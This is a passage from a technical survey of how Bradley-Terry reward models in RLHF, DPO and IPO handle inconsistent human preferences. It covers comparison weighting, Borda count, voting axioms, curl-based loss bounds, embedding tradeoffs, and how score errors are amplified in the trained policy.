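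| Frequencies of pairs 1–2, 1–3 and 2–3 | 1 over 2 (true: 0.55) | 1 over 3 (true: 0.55) | 2 over 3 (true: 0.95) | Order of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 : 1 | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 2, 1, 3 |
| 1 : 10 : 10 | 0.13 | 0.59 | 0.91 | 2, 1, 3 |
| 10 : 1 : 10 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 10 : 10 : 1 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 1, 2, 3 |

People's preferences are the same in every row, so which response ranks first depends on how often the developers choose to compare each pair. Collecting more data in the same proportions would not change which response ranks first. As a pair's share of the comparisons falls towards zero, its prediction approaches the value that the addition rule implies from the other two pairs. For response 1 over response 2, that value is 0.06.

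Near-duplicate responses can change how often each pair is compared without anyone intending it. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which agent A beats B with probability 0.55, B beats C with 0.52, and A beats C with 0.90. With one copy of each agent, the fitting condition gives a predicted probability of 0.78 that A beats C. With ten copies of B, only one in 21 comparisons between different agents is between A and C, and the paper reports a prediction of 0.631 (the fitting condition gives 0.62). With more copies of B, the prediction would approach 0.57.

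A language model that samples many similar answers to a prompt creates the same situation. Procaccia and colleagues proposed a weighted loss that gives less weight to responses that have many similar ones in the dataset, and they proved that adding near-duplicates then has little effect on the scores. They also tested the loss on language model answers to a single prompt, with language models as annotators. Adding near-duplicates changed a network's output significantly more when it was trained with the standard loss than when it was trained with the weighted loss.

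*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* tests the projection result with synthetic preferences over 16 items. The researchers altered a set of Bradley-Terry preferences so that no scores could fit them but their projection stayed the same. As the dataset grew from 128 to 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores converged towards the projection, and their typical error against it fell from 0.25 to 0.07. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell proportionally much less, from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points. With the unaltered preferences, it fell from 6.9 to 2.8 points.

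### When the fit is exact

Preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly if the paper's independence condition holds, as it does when preferred responses come from a "good" generator and rejected ones from a separate "bad" generator. If these generators produce responses with probabilities $p_+$ and $p_-$, the data contain "$y$ preferred to $y'$" in proportion to $p_+(y)\,p_-(y')$ and the opposite result in proportion to $p_+(y')\,p_-(y)$, so each response has the strength $p_+(y)/p_-(y)$. Any preferences that fit the model could have come from two such independent generators, but the actual dataset may have come from a different process.

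The paper suggests that strong dependence between the preferred and rejected responses is a warning sign, for example when someone writes the preferred response by editing the rejected one. This is reasonable, but dependence does not prove that the Bradley-Terry model is wrong. Even if labelers judge randomly chosen pairs exactly according to the model, the preferred and rejected responses are generally not independent, because a mediocre response tends to win only when its opponent is poor.

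### Margin and connectivity

Real datasets are finite, so the learned scores also differ from the ones they would converge to with unlimited data. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* identifies two quantities that determine how much this error affects the ranking. One is the margin of a pair, which is the difference between its two true scores. If the estimated difference is off by less than the margin, the pair is still ranked correctly.

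Connectivity measures how well the compared pairs determine the scores that matter at test time. Let $f$ and $g$ be any two score functions that the classifier could learn, and let $\Delta f$ and $\Delta g$ be the score differences that they give to a pair. The connectivity is

$$\lambda = \inf_{f,g} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{compared pairs}}\big[(\Delta f - \Delta g)^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{test responses}}(f-g)}.$$

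A low $\lambda$ means that two score functions can nearly agree on all the training pairs and still disagree widely on the test responses. If each response has its own free score, $\lambda$ reduces to a standard measure of how well connected the graph of compared pairs is. For ten responses, spreading the comparisons over all 45 pairs instead of along a chain of nine pairs makes this measure about twenty times as large.

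When the preferences fit the model, the paper proves that with high probability the share of test pairs in the right order is at least

$$\Pr\big(|\text{margin}| \ge k\big) - \frac{D \cdot \text{Comp}}{k^2 \lambda}$$

for every positive $k$. Here $D$ is a constant, and Comp is a term that grows with the flexibility of the classifier and shrinks with more data. Large margins raise the first term, and high connectivity reduces the second.

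In the synthetic experiments, the researchers spaced the items' scores evenly without changing their order, which enlarged the smallest margins. The classifier then ranked more pairs correctly, though the gain shrank as the data grew. They also varied the rejected responses from very easy to very hard. Both extremes lowered connectivity, and low connectivity reliably went with low accuracy, although high connectivity did not guarantee high accuracy. Choosing rejected responses to maximise connectivity helped only when the margins were already large enough.

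The researchers then trained linear classifiers on 10,000 pairs from each of four public preference datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback, a general collection of responses to instructions.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

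SHP has the smallest margins but outperforms both safety datasets, which fits the claim that connectivity matters. However, the experiment compares only four datasets, and UltraFeedback had the advantage of matching the test data. Another reward model supplied the test labels by scoring each response, so they contain no cycles. The experiment therefore concerns errors from limited data. Better connectivity brings the scores closer to the projection, but the projection itself is wrong if preferences don't fit the model.

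### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues study what the classifier learns when labels depend on hidden context, meaning information missing from the classifier's input, such as the annotator's identity or the criterion the annotator was applying. The fitted scores combine the different contexts, and they do so by Borda count when all pairs of responses are compared equally often. In effect, the classifier replaces each person's valuation of a response with the response's percentile in that person's ranking, then ranks responses by their average percentile. A response therefore gains little extra score when a few people value it enormously.

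Siththaranjan and colleagues' main illustration is a college admissions assistant. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, but a minority badly needs the information. A classifier trained on the users' choices learns to give responses that mention the grant a low score. This harm can occur even when the preferences fit the model. If the choice is only between a response that mentions the grant and one that doesn't, a Bradley-Terry classifier can exactly match the true share of users who prefer each. The harm arises because comparisons record which response people prefer but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the order of average utilities from such data. The classifier's scores do rank responses by average utility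 in some cases, for instance if hidden context adds the same kind of independent random variation to the utility of every response.

A synthetic experiment in the paper shows how much the two orders can differ. The alternatives are numbers $a$ between 0 and 1. Everyone values an alternative below 0.8 at $a$, but from 0.8 upwards half of the people value it at $2a$ and the other half at zero. The average value is $a$ throughout, so the alternatives from 0.8 upwards are the best on average. But their Borda counts lie between 0.45 and 0.55, the same range as for alternatives worth only 0.35 to 0.45. The trained scores closely followed the Borda counts.

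They also studied HH-RLHF, in which annotators judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They tested classifiers on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A classifier trained only on the helpfulness labels preferred the harmful answer to a safe one for 52% of these prompts, one trained only on the harmlessness labels for 4%, and one trained on both for 25%. This is as one would expect if the classifier averages the two criteria, but it doesn't show that the averaging follows Borda count rather than some other rule.

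### Is Borda count a bad rule?

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) presents the Borda result as a defect. In its example, two people out of five rank red over green over blue, and three rank blue over red over green. Blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two, so it is the Condorcet winner, the candidate that wins every head-to-head majority vote. But red has 7 Borda points and blue has 6. The example belongs to Bertrand and colleagues' family, with blue as player 1, $\gamma = 0.6$ and $\delta = 1$.

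Red could still be a reasonable choice, because nobody puts it last, whereas two people out of five put blue last. Borda count also has a property that many people would want. If two separate groups of voters each choose the same winner, the combined group chooses it too. Lanctot and colleagues call this population consistency, and they cite a theorem that no deterministic voting rule can have it and also always elect the Condorcet winner. Developers who reject Borda count for ignoring majorities must therefore give up population consistency or use a randomised rule.

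This defence applies to the order of the scores, but not to the prediction that 39% of people prefer response 1 to response 2 when 55% do. It also requires every pair of responses to be compared equally often, which nobody guarantees in practice. The Borda order of two responses also depends on which other responses are in the data. In the earlier example, response 2 ranks above response 1 only because labelers also compared it with the flawed response 3.

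According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Xiao and colleagues showed in 2025 that RLHF respects majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison. But with one label per pair, the recorded majority is just that evaluator's choice, which will often differ from the population's majority when people split 55 to 45.

### Unanimous preferences and reweighting

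Pareto optimality is a weaker requirement, under which a response that everyone prefers to another must get the higher score. Borda count satisfies it because everyone who ranks $a$ above $b$ gives $a$ more points. But *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proved that a Bradley-Terry classifier can violate it when the score must be a weighted sum of fixed features. In the same setting, the classifier can also violate pairwise majority consistency. This requires that if the majority preferences between pairs form a ranking, and some weighting of the features can produce that ranking, the scores must follow it.

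In the counterexample, each response has two features. One group of voters values the sum of the features, and a smaller group wants as little as possible of the first. Responses $a$, $b$ and $c$ have feature values (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0), so the larger group ranks them $a$, $b$, $c$ and the smaller group ranks them in reverse. The win totals put $b$ exactly midway between $a$ and $c$, and a weighted sum of the features can produce this spacing only if it ignores the second feature. The counterexample also includes a response very close to $c$, with slightly less of the first feature and somewhat more of the second. Both groups prefer it to $c$, but the classifier gives it a lower score because the comparison between two nearly identical responses has too little influence on the loss to change the weights. The full proof also adds near-copies of $a$ and $b$.

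Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, found that the best fit can reverse a unanimous choice even with more flexible scores. They constructed preferences for which this happens for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for small neural networks of any fixed width with bounded parameters. They treat the voters as principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, because a large group of human raters will seldom be unanimous. That also limits how far the result applies to ordinary human labels.

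The difference between two responses' features has a direction and a length. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that linear scores respect every unanimous preference, including those on pairs that nobody compared, if the differences in the compared pairs cover all directions uniformly and have equal length. Uniform directions alone are not enough. Developers can equalise the lengths by rescaling the feature differences in the loss, but evening out the directions may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting new ones. Hollender and Kraiczy propose this as a research programme and don't prove that reweighting works for an arbitrary dataset.

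Pairwise majority consistency is harder to guarantee. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* credits Hollender and Kraiczy with restoring it as well, but the November 2026 version of their paper proves that it can fail even with ideal data. They also doubt that it is desirable here. If two groups of voters want different things, the rule would have to follow the first group completely when it has 51% of the voters and the second completely when the first has 49%, even though a compromise might serve both better. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) argues that some voting axioms concern choosing a single winner and have no clear meaning for a model that scores many responses.

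Developers who want Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency can replace the loss. Ge and colleagues designed a rule for linear scores that satisfies both, and *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) obtains both with linear programming. Reweighting keeps the usual training method, but developers must decide which comparisons should count equally. Hollender and Kraiczy leave open whether there is a natural standard for this based on the feature space, or whether the weights should follow the comparisons that matter in the application.

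## Errors that a larger model cannot remove

A Bradley-Terry classifier can be wrong for three reasons. It may have been trained on too few comparisons, so its scores still reflect chance differences in the sample. Its network may be too small to give every response the best-fitting score. Or people's preferences may not fit any set of scores. More comparisons reduce the first error, and a larger network reduces the second. But if no scores fit the preferences, some error remains however much data and capacity developers add.

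### Curl and the existence of scores

For three responses A, B and C to the same prompt, let $\ell_{AB}$ be the true log-odds that people prefer A to B. The curl of the triangle is the sum of the log-odds on a trip around it:

$$\mathrm{curl}(A,B,C) = \ell_{AB} + \ell_{BC} + \ell_{CA}.$$

Because swapping two responses reverses the sign of their log-odds, a triangle has zero curl exactly when its log-odds satisfy the addition rule. That rule is equivalent to the Bradley-Terry model, so scores that match the preferences exist exactly when every triangle has zero curl.

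The term comes from vector calculus, and *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) applies it to ranking. The paper treats comparisons as a flow along the edges of a graph whose nodes are the items. Log-odds are one of its measures of preference strength. Hodge theory, a branch of geometry, splits any such flow into three parts. The gradient part consists of score differences, the curl part circulates around triangles, and the harmonic part circulates only around longer loops.

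The harmonic part matters when some pairs have no comparisons. If labelers compare four responses only in a ring (A with B, B with C, C with D, D with A), the data contain no triangle to check, but the log-odds around the ring may not sum to zero. When labelers have compared every pair, zero curl on every triangle means that the log-odds also sum to zero around longer loops.

Jiang and colleagues compare the condition to currency markets. Each currency can have a single price exactly when no trader can profit by exchanging money through three currencies and back to the first, and the curl is the logarithm of what one unit becomes after that round trip. They also point out that large curl can leave the broad ranking intact. People may have no consistent ranking of hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or of caviar, foie gras and truffles, and still agree that they prefer the second group to the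 first.

### A cycle and two transitive triangles

Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 2/3. Every log-odds is $\log 2$, so the curl is $3\log 2 \approx 2.08$. If labelers compare all pairs equally often, each response wins as often as it loses, so the best scores are equal and every prediction is 0.5. The average loss is 0.693, whereas the true probabilities would give 0.637. The excess loss is about 0.057 nats per pair (nats are the units of a loss that uses natural logarithms), and no choice of scores can lower it.

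The earlier example of one short and two long answers has no cycle. The short answer beats each long one with probability 0.55, and the better long answer beats the flawed one with probability 0.95. The curl is 0.20 + 2.94 − 0.20 = 2.94, which is larger than the cycle's, and the excess loss is also higher, at 0.070.

A large curl can also do little harm. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with probability 0.99, the curl is 4.60. The best scores still put the responses in the right order, and the excess loss is only 0.0095. The addition rule would require A to beat C with probability 0.9999, which is far from 0.99 in log-odds but close to it in probability.

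### How consistent people produce a cycle

A population can have cyclic preferences even if nobody in it does. Suppose one third of people rank the responses A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. This is Condorcet's paradox from voting theory.

Curl requires much less disagreement. If 70% of people rank the responses A, B, C and 30% rank them in reverse, A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with probability 0.70. These preferences contain no cycle, but under the addition rule A would have to beat C with probability 0.84. Pooling averages people's probabilities, and the log-odds of an average generally differ from the average of the log-odds. So pooled preferences can have curl even if each person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

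Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, studied how likely cycles are. They assume that each of at least three labelers has a strict ranking of $n$ responses and draws it independently of the others. In one version all rankings are equally likely. In the other, labelers build their rankings as in the Plackett-Luce model, and the responses' weights (the exponentials of their scores) stay between two positive bounds. In both versions, the probability that the majority preferences contain a cycle is at least

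$$1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. With weighted rankings, the constants depend on the number of labelers and the bounds on the weights.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* describes this as a result about a growing pool of annotators, but the result is about a growing number of responses. The theorem also requires only one cycle among the responses. If three labelers rank at random, any given triple is cyclic with probability 1/18. Ten responses form 120 triples, of which about seven would be cyclic on average.

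The theorem's assumptions also limit it mostly to error from limited data. With weighted rankings, the pairwise preferences of a large population fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so the cycles come from the small number of labelers. For any fixed set of responses with different weights, enough labelers would remove them. But the cycle in Condorcet's example of three equal groups remains however many people the developers ask.

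Liu and colleagues also considered populations in which the share of people holding each of the six possible rankings of three responses was drawn at random. About 6% of these populations had cyclic majority preferences. This figure is more relevant to structural error, but it assumes that all combinations of shares are equally likely, and people in real populations usually agree more than that.

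Their paper claims that a reward model can "capture" any preferences without a cycle. This means only that some set of scores ranks the majority's choice higher in every pair. Training with the Bradley-Terry loss may not find those scores, as the example with the short answer shows.

### Bounds on the excess loss

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, turned curl into bounds on the loss. They define triangle-curl, $\mathcal{I}$, as the average of the squared curl over three responses drawn independently from the same distribution. Squaring stops positive and negative curls from cancelling. For any class of score functions $\mathcal{S}$, the smallest achievable excess loss satisfies

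$$\min_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \big(L(s) - L^*\big) \;\le\; \frac{1}{8}\min_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta s - \Delta s^*)^2\big] + \frac{1}{24}\,\mathcal{I}.$$

Here $L^*$ is the loss of the true probabilities, $\Delta s$ is the score difference for a pair, and $s^*$ gives each response its average log-odds against the others. The first term measures how closely the network can approximate $s^*$, so it shrinks as the network grows. The second term depends only on people's preferences.

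The constants come from a triangle of three equally common responses with curl $c$, where the least-squares fit of score differences to the log-odds is off by $c/3$ on each pair. The second derivative of the logistic loss is at most 1/4, so an error of $m$ in the log-odds adds at most $m^2/8$ to the expected loss. The excess loss per pair of different responses is therefore at most $c^2/72$.

To derive a lower bound, Wills and colleagues also assume that all true preference probabilities, and all predictions the score class can make, lie between some $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. The second derivative is then at least $\delta^2$, so the excess loss is at least $\delta^2\mathcal{I}/6$, or $\delta^2c^2/18$ per pair in the triangle. The table gives both bounds for the three examples. Its last two columns concern accuracy in predicting individual choices.

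| Preferences | Curl | Excess loss | Lower and upper bound | Accuracy lost | Limit on accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle at 2/3 | 2.08 | 0.057 | 0.027 and 0.060 | 17 points | 34 points |
| 0.55, 0.55, 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.070 | 0.001 and 0.120 | 3 points | 37 points |
| 0.99 three times, no cycle | 4.60 | 0.0095 | almost 0 and 0.293 | none | 14 points |

The bounds are close together for the cycle, where every preference is moderate, and far apart when a preference is nearly certain. Without the capacity term, they differ by a factor of $1/(4\delta^2)$. A network without limits on its scores can make predictions arbitrarily close to 0 or 1, so no $\delta$ works for it. Wills and colleagues therefore clip the scores to a fixed range for the lower bound. If the range is from −2 to 2, $\delta$ must be below 0.018 and the bounds differ by a factor of more than 770. Positive triangle-curl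 still guarantees a floor under the loss, but the bounds constrain its size only loosely.

They also assume that both responses in a comparison come independently from the same distribution, that the order of presentation doesn't affect the choice, and that no preference is completely certain.

A further theorem puts all three sources of error into one inequality. For a clipped network that minimises the loss on $n$ comparisons, with probability at least $1-\alpha$,

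$$L - L^* \le C\left(\frac{1}{D^2W^2}\right)^{2\beta/d} + \frac{\mathcal{I}}{24} + 8\mathfrak{R}_n + 2M\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\alpha)}{2n}}.$$

Increasing $D$ and $W$, which set the network's depth and width, shrinks the capacity term. The last two terms come from limited data. $\mathfrak{R}_n$ measures how well the network could fit random labels and can grow with network size. $M$ is the largest possible loss on one comparison. Only the triangle-curl term depends on neither network size nor the amount of data.

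The inequality is impractical for choosing a network size. The exponent contains $d$, the number of input dimensions, and $\beta$, the smoothness of $s^*$ (at most 1). With 100 dimensions and $\beta = 1$, halving the capacity term requires multiplying $DW$ by about 33 million. Real networks may do much better, because the bound covers every score function of that smoothness.

### From excess loss to lost accuracy

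A calibration inequality converts excess loss into a limit on lost accuracy. If $P$ is the classifier's accuracy and $P^*$ is the highest that any predictor could reach, then

$$P^* - P \le \sqrt{2\,(L - L^*)}.$$

For a given pair, a classifier picks the wrong winner only if its prediction and the true probability $p$ fall on opposite sides of one half. The mistake lowers accuracy by $|2p-1|$, which is at most twice the error in the predicted probability. By Pinsker's inequality, that error is at most the square root of half the excess loss. Wills and colleagues present this as a known property of the logistic loss and apply it to DPO, where accuracy measures how often training raises the preferred response's probability relative to the other response's.

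The inequality guarantees high accuracy when excess loss is low, but high excess loss may reduce accuracy only slightly or not at all. In the example with the short answer, the inequality allows accuracy to fall by up to 37 points, but it actually falls by about 3. Triangle-curl can therefore help to set an upper bound on the drop in accuracy, but it cannot prove that accuracy drops at all.

A preference classifier can come close to the lowest loss its network can reach and still pick the wrong response. *Mind the Gap* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) gives an example using a class of score functions that includes the constant zero and, for some pairs of responses, allows only tiny score differences. On one such pair, where everyone prefers the same response, the zero function has almost the lowest loss in the class because no allowed function can separate the two scores by much. But it scores both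 responses equally, and the paper's rule for ties then picks the wrong one every time.

This doesn't contradict the calibration inequality, because the true probabilities would have a loss of zero on that pair, while the zero function's loss is 0.69. Mohri and Zhong's counterexample shows that a classifier whose loss has stopped falling may still rank badly. It doesn't prove the stronger claim in their abstract that minimising the loss "to zero" can leave the ranking error high.

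### What a richer representation changes

Reward models turn a prompt and response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compute the score from it. Two responses with the same embedding must get the same score. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* uses this to split the excess loss into two parts. Let $p$ be the true preference probability for a pair, $\hat p$ the classifier's prediction, and $\tilde p$ the average of $p$ over all pairs that the embedding cannot distinguish from this one. Then

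$$L - L^* = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \tilde p)\big]}_{\text{embedding loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p \,\|\, \hat p)\big]}_{\text{agreement cost}}.$$

The embedding loss comes from treating different responses as the same, so it is zero when the embedding separates all responses. The agreement cost comes from scores that do not match the preferences $\tilde p$ that remain after embedding. It is zero when the embedding gives every response the same numbers, because every $\tilde p$ is then one half, which equal scores match exactly.

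The paper illustrates this with the cycle at 2/3. If the embedding gives A and C the same numbers, their opposite results against B average to one half, which hides the cycle, and the whole excess loss of 0.057 is embedding loss. If the embedding separates all three responses, the excess loss is still 0.057, but all of it is agreement cost.

The example with the short answer behaves differently. If the embedding can't distinguish the short answer from the better long one, the two get equal scores, and the classifier predicts that each beats the flawed answer with probability 0.75. The embedding loss is then 0.081 and the agreement cost is zero. If the embedding separates all three answers, the embedding loss falls to zero and the agreement cost rises to 0.070, so the total is lower. But accuracy drops from 66.7% (counting a tie as half right) to 65.0%, because the classifier now ranks the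 better long answer above the short one instead of tying them.

The total loss of the best scores cannot rise if each richer embedding keeps all the distinctions that the previous one made, because any scores the coarser embedding allows are still available. The paper assumes this kind of nesting when it proves that the squared error from merging responses never increases with the embedding's dimension. It also proves a lower bound on the agreement cost in terms of cycles, and shows that the guaranteed minimum for the cycle part never falls as the dimension grows. It does not prove that the agreement cost itself rises at each step.

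That lower bound also counts only majority cycles, so its cycle part is zero for the example with the short answer. It applies only to classifiers whose predictions are no more extreme than $\tilde p$ on any pair. The paper calls this condition mild, but the best fit in the same example violates it by predicting 0.71 for a pair whose true probability is 0.55. A classifier that satisfied the condition could not predict more than 0.60 for the pair whose true probability is 0.95.

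### Experiments on jokes, sushi and chatbot responses

The researchers tested the decomposition on synthetic preferences and on three public datasets. Jester contains people's ratings of jokes, Sushi contains rankings of types of sushi, and MT-Bench contains human judgments of chatbot responses in multi-turn conversations. The researchers converted the ratings and rankings into pairwise preferences and represented the items with pretrained sentence encoders. They then varied the embedding's dimension, grouped items with the same embedding, and fitted one score to each group.

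On all three datasets, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the dimension grew. The total was often lowest at an intermediate dimension, although the paper says only that this "may" be true for MT-Bench. The paper plots these results without giving numbers, so it is hard to judge how much the total rises beyond its lowest point.

If the embeddings are nested and the scores fit as well as possible, the preferences alone cannot make the total rise. The researchers fitted the scores by gradient descent with shrinking steps, which may have stopped short of the best fit when there were many groups. In the DPO version, they kept the policy fixed and averaged its implicit rewards within each group instead of refitting it for each dimension, so a finer grouping was not guaranteed to fit the preferences better.

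Another synthetic experiment alternated between fitting the reward and shifting the responses towards high-scoring ones. The total excess loss rose over ten rounds. The paper proves that such a procedure has no built-in tendency to reduce either the embedding error or the frequency of cycles, and that it can settle only where the reward is constant on the remaining responses. These results are a reason for caution about repeated optimisation on changing data, but they don't concern the effect of a larger network on fixed data.

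### Do larger reward models get worse?

The theory predicts that as models get larger, the best achievable loss will level off at a floor and will not rise. In practice, a larger model can still do worse if it overfits a small dataset, and a better fit can reduce accuracy, as in the example with the short answer.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, used the standard Bradley-Terry loss to train models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million preference pairs from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. The loss on tests with deliberately flawed responses fell steadily with more training for models of every size. On tests with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding, larger models improved on more of the benchmarks. Tests of subjective preference showed no scaling trend.

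This pattern fits a structural floor, since correct answers can always be scored above incorrect ones, while subjective preferences may not fit any set of scores. But Wang and colleagues attribute the missing trend to style. Their larger models were more neutral about style, while some of the human and AI judges behind the tests favoured particular styles, such as longer responses. Unlike the tests, the training data labelled the response with more net votes as the preferred one in each pair. Each response therefore had a single score, and the labels for a question could not form a cycle. Training on such data cannot show how a larger model handles cyclic labels.

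Larger published reward models are not always better. According to *RM-R1* (2025), some scalar reward models with 7 or 8 billion parameters outperform versions from the same developers with 20 or 27 billion. The paper's own reward models, which write out their reasoning before judging, were trained at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the larger ones gained more from training. A few pairs of published models are weak evidence that size itself is harmful, because developers may change the data and training too.

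*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) reports that validation loss falls predictably as reward models get larger. This is evidence against a general rule that larger reward models are worse. However, these models learn to recognise which policy produced a response, so the result provides little information about conflicting human preferences.

Even the true probabilities have a positive loss when people disagree, so a loss that stops falling at a positive value does not establish a structural floor. To test for one, researchers would need many judgments of every pair in a set of triples to estimate both the loss of the true probabilities and the loss of the best possible scores. They could then check whether the loss of larger models levels off at the second value.

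## How classifier errors pass into RLHF, DPO and IPO

Preference optimisation converts scores into probabilities of writing each response. In RLHF and DPO the conversion is exponential, so a moderate error in the scores can become a very large one in the language model. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) limits this effect but ranks the responses in the same order.

### The optimal policy for given scores

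The formula for the optimal RLHF policy, which was the starting point for DPO, follows from the RLHF objective. For a single prompt, dividing the objective by $\tau$ and putting everything under one logarithm gives

$$\frac{J(\pi)}{\tau} = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\tau}}{\pi(y)} = \log Z - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*), \qquad \pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\tau}}{Z}.$$

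$Z$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is zero when the two policies are the same and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum.

Suppose the classifier's scores differ from the correct ones by errors $e(y)$. The optimal policy's odds of writing A rather than B then change by the factor

$$\exp\left(\frac{e(A)-e(B)}{\tau}\right).$$

An error of $\varepsilon$ in the score difference multiplies the odds by $\exp(\varepsilon/\tau)$. If $\tau$ is 0.1, an error of 0.1 multiplies the odds by 2.7, an error of 0.5 by 148, and an error of 1 by about 22,000.

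In the earlier example, 55% of people prefer the short response 1 to each of the long responses, 2 and 3, and 95% prefer response 2 to response 3, which is flawed. If each pair is compared equally often, the fitted scores for responses 1, 2 and 3 are about 0.89, 1.33 and 0. If the reference policy gives all three equal probability and $\tau$ is 0.1, the optimal policy gives 98.8% of its probability to response 2 and 1.2% to response 1, even though 55% of people prefer response 1 to response 2.

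The classifier predicted a 0.39 probability that response 1 is preferred, where the true probability was 0.55. If the score difference had matched the true preference, the policy would write response 1 about seven times as often as response 2. Instead, it writes response 2 about 83 times as often as response 1, so the error changed the policy's odds by a factor of about 620.

A larger $\tau$ weakens the effect. At $\tau = 1$ the policy gives the three responses probabilities of 34%, 52% and 14%. But with a uniform reference policy, response 2 is still the most likely at every $\tau$.

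### When DPO has the same optimum

DPO reaches the same policy as RLHF without a separate classifier. Azar and colleagues prove that this holds even if the Bradley-Terry model is false. A policy's DPO loss is the Bradley-Terry loss of its implicit scores, and every set of scores has an optimal policy. The policy with the lowest DPO loss is therefore the optimal policy for the scores with the lowest Bradley-Terry loss, so DPO also gives response 2 a probability of 98.8%.

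The proof requires that finite best-fitting scores exist and that both methods use the same comparisons, reference policy and $\tau$. The policy must also be able to take any form, because a restricted policy class can add its own errors.

In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) claim that a further condition is necessary. According to their theorem, DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives only if the RLHF optimum gives the preferred response in every pair a higher probability than the rejected one.

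This condition can easily fail. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, but the reference policy writes B 1,000 times as often as A. With $\tau = 0.1$, the score difference of 0.41 raises A's odds by a factor of about 58, so the optimal policy still writes B 17 times as often. But the DPO loss for this pair is lowest at the same odds, which is consistent with the proof by Azar and colleagues and contradicts the necessity claim.

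The condition does matter for another reason. Both methods raise the preferred response's probability relative to the reference policy, but this may not make it more likely than the rejected response. Yang and colleagues propose adding a constraint that requires the policy itself to favour the preferred response.

### Small average errors, large losses

Score errors can change the odds between responses a lot while barely lowering the true objective. Suppose for the moment that correct scores exist. By the first formula, a policy $\pi$ falls short of the optimum by $\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. If no score is off by more than $\varepsilon$, the policy that is optimal for the wrong scores falls short by at most $2\varepsilon$, because the errors can raise its apparent value by at most $\varepsilon$ and lower the true optimum's by at most $\varepsilon$. For example, if two responses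 have nearly equal true scores, errors can reverse their order with little loss in the objective.

This guarantee requires every score to be accurate, whereas developers measure average error on a sample. Suppose the reference policy produces a certain bad response once in a million times. The classifier correctly gives every other response a score of 0, but it gives the bad one 1.5 instead of its true score of −1. The average error over the reference policy's responses is only 0.0000025, and a dataset of 100,000 pairs would probably not contain the bad response. But at $\tau = 0.1$ the optimal policy weights the bad response by $e^{1.5/0.1}$, or about 3.3 million, and so produces it 77% of the time. At $\tau = 0.2$ it does so 0.2% of the time.

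Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a sufficiently low expected error in the learned reward guarantees low regret, meaning that the resulting policy loses little true reward compared with the best one. They also proved that for any fixed level of error, there are data distributions under which a learned reward with that error can lead to a policy with high regret. Regularisation of the kind used in RLHF doesn't remove this problem.

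How low the error must be depends on the probability of the rarest response. If every response appears in the data with probability at least $q$, an average absolute error of $\epsilon$ means that no single score is off by more than $\epsilon/q$, so the shortfall is at most $2\epsilon/q$. If $q$ is one in a million, keeping this bound below 0.1 requires an average error below 0.00000005. For a language model, $q$ is far smaller because the model can write so many different responses.

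Yang and colleagues derive a more encouraging bound on the policy's error in terms of the gap in training loss, and this bound doesn't loosen as the number of pairs grows. But it holds only under the Bradley-Terry model, excludes preferences that are almost certain, and limits only the average error on the training pairs, which may not include the response in the example above.

### Unanimous labels cancel the KL penalty

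In that example, a larger $\tau$ would have prevented the damage, but Azar and colleagues describe a case in which no value of $\tau$ helps. If everyone prefers A to B, the Bradley-Terry probability must be 1, which requires an infinite score difference. Dividing that difference by $\tau$ leaves it infinite, so the optimal policy never generates B, even if B is nearly as good and the reference policy often produces it.

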